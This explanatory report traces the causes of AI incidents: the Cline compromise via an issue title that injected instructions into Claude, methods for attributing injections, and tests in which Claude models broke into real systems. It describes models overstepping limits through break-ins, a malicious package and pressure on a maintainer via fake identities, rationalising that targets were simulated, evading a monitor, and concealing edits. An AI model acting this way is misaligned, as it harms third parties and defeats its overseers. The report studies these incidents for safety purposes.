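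The routing fault was harder to recognise because the share of requests it affected changed. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared work made it much more common, and InfoQ reports that it reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a consistently bad experience and others noticed nothing, and the two groups could reasonably have drawn different conclusions about the model.

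The bug in the chip software was the hardest to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching debugging tools on or off could make the fault appear or disappear. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. They confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5. They also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution but could not reproduce the fault there, so that attribution is less certain.

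The faults also overlapped, which made it easy to stop investigating too early. On 9 September, Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two separate issues as resolved while the company kept investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. The full report eight days later described three issues. An investigator who finds a real fault still has to check whether it explains all the symptoms.

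In April 2026, Anthropic narrowed down the cause of complaints about Claude Code and two related products by comparing them with its API, through which other software uses the same models. Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that the API was unaffected, but doesn't explain how. If that is right, the cause had to be something the products added, such as their prompts, settings or handling of the history. Engineers then found the 3 per cent drop by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and measuring the effect. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it was not specific to the newer model.

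The caching bug took more than a week to find. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for engineers to reproduce. Once a session triggered the bug, the scaffold kept only the most recent block of reasoning, and Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. If a user had asked Claude to explain an earlier action in such a session, it would have had to invent the reason or guess it from the action itself.

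Users could tell that Claude's behaviour had changed, but not what had caused the change. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude more often edited code without researching first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely matched what Anthropic later reported, but a weaker model would have left much the same traces in the files.

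Dates can help rule out some of these faults as the cause of a single harmful act. The product faults of spring 2026 are unlikely to have caused the PocketOS deletion, because Cursor was not among the affected products and Anthropic reversed the last of the changes on 20 April, four days before the agent deleted the volume.

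## The Cline compromise: tracing an action to planted text

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. Three weeks earlier, a stranger had planted an instruction where an AI agent working for Cline's developers would read it. A copy of the text survives, so someone clearly attempted a prompt injection, but it is harder to show that the injection led to the release.

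### From an issue title to a release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated GitHub job that used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming issues, which are bug reports and requests. Adnan Khan found a flaw in the job, which he describes in *Clinejection* (2026). Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, the issue's title was copied straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands on the machine. A stranger could therefore write a title that told Claude to fetch and run the stranger's own code.

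The job had no permission to change Cline's code or publish anything. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with another job that published a test release every night. Code running in the first job could leave files in the cache for the second to load. The second job's publishing credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool, and left the exposed one working. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working Cline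 credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its credentials.

On 17 February at 3:26 am Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. According to OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent Summer Yue had connected to her inbox. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30.

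Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counts about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. This is plausible, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security firm Socket's estimate of around 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated build systems also download packages. The advisory rates the severity as low. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), agreed because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

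### Which links have direct evidence

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger planted an instruction in an issue title | Archived copy with the time | Shown |
| The title reached Claude | The job's settings | Very likely |
| Claude obeyed it | Khan's tests on a copy of the project | Inferred |
| The attacker's code altered the cache | Odd failures in the nightly job | Inferred |
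| The attacker took the npm token from the nightly job | The job had access to the token | Inferred |
| Someone used that token for the release | Cline's account and npm's records | Shown |
| The same person planted the title and made the release | None that is direct | Unknown |

The archived title comes from Michael Bargury's investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). The stranger opened the issue on 28 January at 03:51 UTC, then closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". This was 12 days before Khan went public, so the attacker can't have got the idea from his article. Bargury thinks the attacker copied it from the project Khan had used for testing, which Khan confirmed had been public.

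No published account includes a transcript of Claude's run on 28 January. Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed a similar title in all his tests but doesn't say how many he ran. If he ran five, his results would be consistent with the model obeying as little as 55 per cent of the time.

How the token was stolen is also uncertain. Khan noticed failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of a cache-attack tool he had released. He called the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Cline explains how an attacker could have reached the publishing credentials but does not say that this one did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the method of theft "has not been publicly confirmed". The inferred route is still by far the best explanation, because the issue title, the failures,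 the anonymous email and the release came in the order that route would produce, and the published accounts offer no alternative.

It is much less clear whether one person did all this. Bargury's report attributes both the theft and the release to the account that opened the issue, with "HIGH confidence". His working notes from the day before, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate the account's link to the release as low, with "no direct evidence". Bargury was using Claude to help with the investigation, and an earlier draft in the same notes linked the attacker's account to Khan on circumstantial evidence such as timing and technique. Khan denied that the account was his, and the draft changed. The anonymous email also shows that whoever held the credentials was willing to talk about them, so a second person could have obtained the token.

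### What each repair would have prevented

If the inferred chain is right, the planted text, Claude's compliance, the job's permissions and the surviving token were all necessary for the release. A repair that removed any one of them would have prevented it.

| Repair on its own | What it would have prevented | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| A model that refused the request | The attacker's code running | Other wordings that might work |
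| No command access for the issue-sorting agent | The attacker's code running | Misleading replies to users |
| No shared cache in publishing jobs | The theft of publishing credentials by this route | Exposure of the first job's own key for Claude |
| Separate publishing accounts for test releases | An unauthorised ordinary release | Unauthorised test releases |
| Deleting the right npm token on 9 February | The release on 17 February | The earlier theft |
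| npm refusing releases made with an ordinary token | Use of the stolen token to publish | An attack through the publishing job itself |

Khan recommended the restrictions on commands, caches and accounts. Cline removed the issue-sorting job and stopped using caches in its publishing jobs, but by then the attacker probably had the token. Removing the job soon after Khan's first report would have prevented the attack, since the stranger opened the issue 27 days after that report.

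The last two repairs in the table would have stopped the release even if the inferred chain is wrong. If the attacker got the token without involving Claude, a better model would have made no difference, but deleting the token would still have worked. An investigator can therefore be much surer that the mishandled token was a cause of the release than that the injection was.

This doesn't make the token the most important cause in every sense. The attacker chose to misuse it, and Cline had exposed it by giving an agent that read strangers' messages far more power than it needed to sort them. Claude's contribution is the hardest to judge without a comparison like the one suggested for PocketOS, in which several models would read the same title in a copy of the job.

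### Removing a passage and measuring the change

To show that Claude acted because of the title, an investigator with the full prompt could remove the title and see how much less likely the action becomes. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe this method, called leave-one-out. Divide the input into passages *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, which can be documents, tool results or messages from other agents. Let *I* be the instruction, *T* all the passages together, and *O* the recorded output. The score of passage *i* is

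*s<sub>i</sub>* = *p*(*O* | *I*, *T*) − *p*(*O* | *I*, *T* without *T<sub>i</sub>*)

If the model gives the recorded command a probability of 0.60 with the title and 0.01 without it, the title scores 0.59. Counterfactual replay estimates this change by running the agent many times, whereas here the investigator reads each probability directly from the model. That requires access to token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Each probability is also for the output's exact wording, so the score can be high even if the model would have done the same thing in slightly different words without the title.

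Like any but-for test, leave-one-out fails when two passages are redundant, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Wang, Zou and colleagues give the example of a question about a television series. A planted instruction to answer "April 22, 2025" and an ordinary sentence giving the same date both score close to zero.

One alternative is to show the model each passage by itself and measure how likely the output is. This handles the television example but misses passages that work only in combination, such as a definition of a person's favourite phrase and an instruction to output it. Shapley values handle both cases but are slow to calculate for a long input.

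### Searching long inputs

TracLLM reduces the work by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it splits them into eight groups, scores each one, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until each remaining group holds one passage, which takes about six rounds of at most ten groups. The scoring combines leave-one-out, single-passage and Shapley scores.

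Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the model's attention weights instead. As a model processes each token, it assigns weights to the other tokens that determine how much each one contributes to the calculation. AttnTrace scores a passage by the weight that its tokens receive from the output:

score = (1/*K*) × (sum of the average attention to the passage's *K* highest-weighted tokens)

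AttnTrace uses only the top five tokens because a few tokens, often punctuation marks, carry most of the useful signal. Several planted passages with the same aim can also split the attention between them, so each looks less important. To counter this, it repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40 per cent of the passages, and averages the scores.

Both teams tested their methods on questions about long documents, using a small Llama model. The table gives results for documents averaging about 11,000 words, with the same malicious instruction inserted five times. Precision is the share of the five returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method found.

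| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

Recall could not reach 1, because some instructions spanned two passages and each method could return only five passages. Shapley values matched TracLLM when the researchers used 20 random orders, but computing them then took 1,876 seconds.

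Testing each passage alone looks efficient here only because every copy of the instruction could work by itself. In a test with GPT-4o-mini where two planted passages had to work together, this method's recall was 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. AttnTrace reached 0.98 in a similar test and took about 21 seconds. Asking the model takes little compute but is easy to sabotage. When Wang, Zou and colleagues inserted a request not to cite the passage into false documents, GPT-4o's recall on one set of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

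A high attention weight doesn't prove that the output would have changed without the passage, so an investigator should remove the passage and run the model again. When Wang, Geng and colleagues put three copies of the instruction in the input, the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Removing the five passages AttnTrace had picked cut this to 1 per cent. For closed models such as GPT-5, AttnTrace runs the same input and output through a small open model. The attention weights then come from the substitute, but the removal test can still be run on the original model. On GPT-5, removing the passages cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to zero.

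These scores measure how well a method finds planted text when an attack has already succeeded. An investigator often doesn't know whether there was an attack, and a method that always returns five passages will return five harmless ones if there was none. Wang, Geng and colleagues partly address this by passing the top three passages to a separate injection detector, DataSentinel. When given whole documents, DataSentinel had flagged every clean input as malicious. When given only the selected passages, it flagged 6 per cent of clean inputs but missed up to 21 per cent of attacks, depending on the type.

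### Testing a tool call before it runs

Some researchers now use attribution to stop injections before they do harm. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes checking what caused each tool call. It argues that filtering out text that resembles an attack is the wrong approach, because attackers can hide a request in an ordinary-looking description of a workflow.

*CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out just before an agent takes a privileged action. If a web page or tool result contributes more to the action than the user's request does, the system cleans that text before the agent continues. Checking only privileged actions takes less time than cleaning every input. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of a malicious action becomes exponentially small.

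*AgentSentry* (2026) saves the agent's state after a tool returns a result. It then replays the next decision both with the original input and with parts of it masked, without letting any action take effect. It also carries forward evidence from earlier steps, since an instruction may influence a choice several steps later. Its main test was AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and injections.

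Such tests work better when the agent isn't supposed to act on the text it reads. When a user asks for a summary of a report, nothing in the report should lead the agent to send an email. But an agent that sorts bug reports is supposed to act on what strangers write, so an honest report may well influence its action more than the developer's general instruction. CausalArmor's test could also miss two planted passages when either alone is enough to cause the action, for the same reason that leave-one-out does.

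### Planted text that made no difference

Planted text can be in an agent's input without affecting what the agent does. In an invented example, a planted comment tells an agent to install a software package that the project's own setup guide also recommends, and the agent installs it. The table shows the probability that the agent installs the package under each of three possible explanations.

| Text in the input | Comment is idle | Comment is redundant | Neither text matters |
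|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and guide | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Guide only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Comment only | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Removing only the comment gives the same result in all three cases. Removing only the guide makes installations rare only if the comment is idle, in which case the guide caused the installation and the attack failed. Removing both texts separates the other two cases. If installations become rare, the comment is redundant. Either text would have been enough, and the NESS test counts both as causes. If installations continue as before, neither text matters, and the investigator should look at the model itself and the developer's standing instructions.

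The details of an action can sometimes show whether planted text caused it, without a test that removes the text. The title planted at Cline named a specific version of a package, stored in the attacker's copy of the project. If a transcript showed Claude requesting that version, the title would almost certainly be the cause, since Claude had no other reason to request it.

### Planted text from an earlier session

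The opposite mistake is to rule out an attack because the current input looks clean, when the planted text may have entered the agent's memory in an earlier session. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two equations:

*M<sub>t</sub>* = *U*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *τ<sub>t</sub>*)

*c<sub>t</sub>* = *ρ*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x<sub>t</sub>*)

Before each session *t*, the agent retrieves *c<sub>t</sub>*, the part of its memory *M* that seems relevant to the task *x<sub>t</sub>*. After the session, it updates *M* using the transcript *τ<sub>t</sub>*. The attacker adds text once, to something the agent reads in an early session, and succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in a later one.

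Attribution within the later session can at best identify the retrieved memory, though it can do this well. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested TracLLM on an agent that works with health records, where three of the 50 entries the agent retrieved were poisoned. TracLLM found at least 98 per cent of the poisoned entries, and removing the five entries it picked cut the attack's success rate from 74–93 per cent to at most 7 per cent. But finding a false memory doesn't show whether an attacker planted it or the model made it up.

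To find out, an investigator has to replay events from the session that created the memory, with the suspected text removed. Suppose that a planted document makes the agent store a false note in 30 per cent of replays, and that the note causes a leak in half of the later sessions. Neither happens without the document. The document then causes a leak 15 per cent of the time. An investigator who replayed only the first session would see no leaks, and one who replayed only the second could trace a leak to the note but not to the document.

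Delayed injection works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used planted text to make them store false memories about their users, which could affect later conversations after the original text was gone. Probes of models' internal activations could distinguish injected examples from others, scoring 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they worked less well when transferred between models. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are easier to poison, and that existing injection defences only partly protect them.

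The stored text doesn't have to look like an instruction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack called MemoryGraft, which adds harmful procedures to an agent's record of past successes. The agent later imitates these procedures on similar tasks. Searching the memory for suspicious commands could miss such an entry, so the investigator needs to know which session and source each entry came from.

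The Cline case also involved a delay, but the influence probably passed through a cache and a stolen token instead of an agent's memory. On 17 February, 20 days after the stranger posted the title, whoever published the release needed only the token, so there was no model action to attribute at that point. An investigator has to work back from the token to the jobs that could read it, then to the job that shared their cache, and then to what that job's agent had read.

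## Anthropic's four incidents: from misconfiguration to misalignment

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests, and attributed the break-ins mainly to a fault in the test set-up. By September it had found a fourth case and concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. Neither account involves planted text, so investigators have to decide how much to attribute to the scaffold and how much to the model. Anthropic had full transcripts and could rerun the models, which few investigators can do, yet it revised its first attribution after only a month.

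### One test set-up, four break-ins

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that had found three incidents by its second day. All three happened in capture-the-flag challenges run with Irregular, an outside company. In these challenges, a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

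The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access. As is normal in tests of what a model can do, the models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did | How it ended |
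|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Took the real company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials inside the test led to the real internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
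| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring systems and got into one | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model cut off its own target, and the command for quitting failed | Broke into an outsider's machine and read personal information | The model used up its token budget |

Anthropic disclosed the Opus 4.6 case on 9 September. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and a wider search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

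In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" means scaffold). It argued that the models had been told something false about the internet, and that realistic details were not clear evidence that a target was real, because security tests often include them. The models had pursued only the task they were set, and the newest had stopped once it recognised a real company.

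This argument holds only if the models really believed that their targets were part of the exercise, which would make the attacks mistakes rather than misalignment. The evidence that they believed this was mostly what they wrote in their chains of thought.

Some of the evidence in the July report already pointed to misalignment rather than misconfiguration. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company's system was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued that it must be in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

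Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, took an intermediate position, attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, and noting that the false statement about internet access had contributed. The September report called the two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published the first report six days after finding them. The affected organisations needed to know quickly, but Anthropic could have told them without stating a cause.

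### What Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled about 1 per cent of the outputs as real, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

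The comparison somewhat overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said that the environment was simulated. A careful person who had read that would want more evidence before concluding that the environment was real.

But that assumption should weaken as contrary evidence builds up. In a hypothetical example, someone starts out 95 per cent sure that a system is simulated (odds of 19 to 1), and each output they see is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After five independent outputs, the odds are 19 to 32, so the system is more likely to be real. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and became less willing to admit doubt as it went on.

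Anthropic measured this by pausing copies of the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged in as many as 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might do so. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40 per cent after a context compaction near action 1,690. A compaction changes only the model's record of events, so the model's stated belief depended partly on how the scaffold presented its history.

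The answers also varied with the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. In other cases, Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm. The model withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5 per cent to 2 per cent or less, although the question gave it no new evidence.

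### Changing the evidence and counting the actions

A model's stated belief matters for attribution only if it influenced what the model did. Anthropic tested for this influence by replaying edited transcripts. A Claude model simulated the tools' responses, and a grader model recorded whether the harmful action recurred.

One set of replays began at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the package. When researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs, so its stated doubts made no measurable difference to its decision.

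An explicit statement had a much larger effect. When a tool's output said that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation, the model did not publish the package by the original route in any replay, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model could therefore respond to evidence that the host was real, but it did so reliably only when the text was unambiguous.

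The replays don't establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was probably in a simulation or used the idea as an excuse. The finding that it was reckless is more secure because it doesn't depend on the model's sincerity. Someone who sees even a 5 per cent chance that they are attacking a stranger should stop and check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

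In another set of replays, researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of turns between this reminder and the harmful action.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with as few as 20 replays in each row. With 20, the fall from 90 to 40 per cent would be much too large to be chance, but the differences between 55, 45 and 40 per cent could be. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity created momentum that overrode the instruction, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A simpler possibility is that the model gives more weight to whatever it read last. In either case, a single reminder in the prompt is weak protection during a run of more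 than a thousand actions.

### A lucky stop and a missing exit

In July, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the internal research model had stopped by itself. This model had also thought much harder than Mythos 5 about where it was. After its target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Some of the evidence supported this, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast. But separate copies of the model judged 66 per cent of the evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning. In replays of the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

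The model's decision to stop in one run was little evidence that newer models were safer. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If each further set of ten actions had the same, independent chance of a stop, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If the chances were strongly linked, a run that didn't stop early might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

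The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped in every replay when they wrote that the situation was real, in none when they wrote that it was a simulation, and in 14 per cent when they wrote a neutral opening. Inserting any text may therefore have had some effect, so the neutral opening is a better baseline for this test than the original 5.5 per cent.

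Allowing the model to quit made more difference than any hint about the internet. Researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. This worked best before the model had started on another plan. In replays from the point where it lost its target, the model always quit within four turns. In replays that began while it was deliberating about the internet, it quit within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

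After cutting off its target, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried unprompted to abort the task, but a wrong setting in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has not replayed this case with a working command, but the model's repeated attempts suggest that the break-in would not have happened if the command had worked.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

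Opus 4.7 never claimed that its target was simulated. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, the model said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that the model itself was authorised to access the company's system. It tended to guess that the organisers had arranged the access with the company. The replays tested whether the model's actions depended on the target being real or on having permission.

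| Text added to the transcript | Only read data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that access was forbidden changed the model's behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real, which had almost no effect. This fits the model's own account that it knew the company was real but thought the attack was allowed. The same kind of test undermined Mythos 5's account, because Mythos 5 acted the same way when its stated belief changed. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row, and with that many, the zeros in the last row are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

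Opus 4.7 was still reckless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. Anthropic reports that the model always conceded it lacked authorisation when asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system. But that was a leading question, like Lemkin's to Replit's agent, so the replays are better evidence.

### How much the chain of thought can prove

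A model's chain of thought can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic's offline monitor uses a model to check transcripts for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool results.

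Removing the reasoning sometimes makes a failure harder to detect. The monitor would have caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. An investigator can therefore read a transcript both with and without the reasoning, and try to explain any large difference between the two readings.

Anthropic also looked for signs of unstated belief inside Mythos 5. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns the model's internal activations into a written description. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences. Anthropic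 calls these results weak. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and where it describes a model as "building a justification for continuing", it may only be restating an argument that is explicit in the text.

Another weakness is that models graded most of the outputs, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where a grader that is too strict or too lenient errs in the same direction in both conditions. By that standard, the effects of the outright statement, the scope reminder and the exit are the strongest evidence in the report. The finding that 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers seemed to contain hidden rationalisation is among the weakest. The replays were also partial, starting from transcripts in which the model had already done a lot, so some of the misbehaviour may have been a continuation of its earlier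 behaviour.

Even so, Anthropic writes that it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than replays or interpretability tools, because researchers have more experience with them. This ranking is odd after the July report, since experience helps a reader understand what a model wrote but can't show whether the writing influenced the action.

### What would have prevented the break-ins

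Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models believed. This is clear without a replay, since a model without a connection can't reach anyone else's systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the same point, calling the series a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". But as with PocketOS, a missing safeguard doesn't explain what the models chose to do, and their choices differed widely.

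Clearer limits would probably have helped too. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude would likely not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained what was in scope. The replays partly support this, although they tested reminders given mid-run, not limits set at the start. In August, Anthropic advised testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the claim became false and gave the models a reason to think that whatever they reached was simulated.

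Anthropic compared models by giving each one the transcript up to the decision and sampling one more turn. On the transcript where Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package, Mythos 5 held back 23 per cent of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 every time. On the internal model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The ranking of models therefore depends on the situation, and a single turn shows little about what a model would do over a whole run.

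On these results, the misconfiguration and the model's choice were both but-for causes of the Mythos 5 incident, and the unclear limits were probably a third. For the internal model, the missing exit was another cause. The July report had most of the facts about the set-up right, but it wrongly treated an explanation of how the models reached real systems as a reason to discount what they did there. The September report still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and describes the misalignment as a second failure that the error exposed.

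### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them.

About 0.025 per cent of episodes resembled the incident more closely. In these, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on a website by reasoning that the site was fake, which was true because the training used imitation websites. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

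One training decision probably made things worse. Anthropic had built a few training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, found little difference in its safety tests, and released the version without them because staff found it more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The experiment shows that such training can reduce biased reasoning, but not that its absence caused this incident.

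### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a roughly comparable capture-the-flag challenge in which it deliberately allowed internet access. During the challenge, in late July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

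| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, a split this uneven between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so one bad run may have led to others.

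Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" here too, so its tendency to treat strangers as part of an exercise did not depend on an accidental internet connection. The comparison is still uncontrolled, because the task, prompts and tools all differed from Irregular's. AISI also made mistakes. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and no prompt told it to leave outsiders alone. However, the agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

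This incident was worse than Anthropic's four in one respect. AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged its code in public, whereas Anthropic reported no attempts at concealment.

AISI then ran its own replays, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI edited the summary that the scaffold had produced by context compaction just before the attack, adding facts that showed the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK stopped most attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. A summary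 is also an unusual place for such an order, which would normally come from the user or developer.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude keep such files too, so the file was no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence of bias.

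Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

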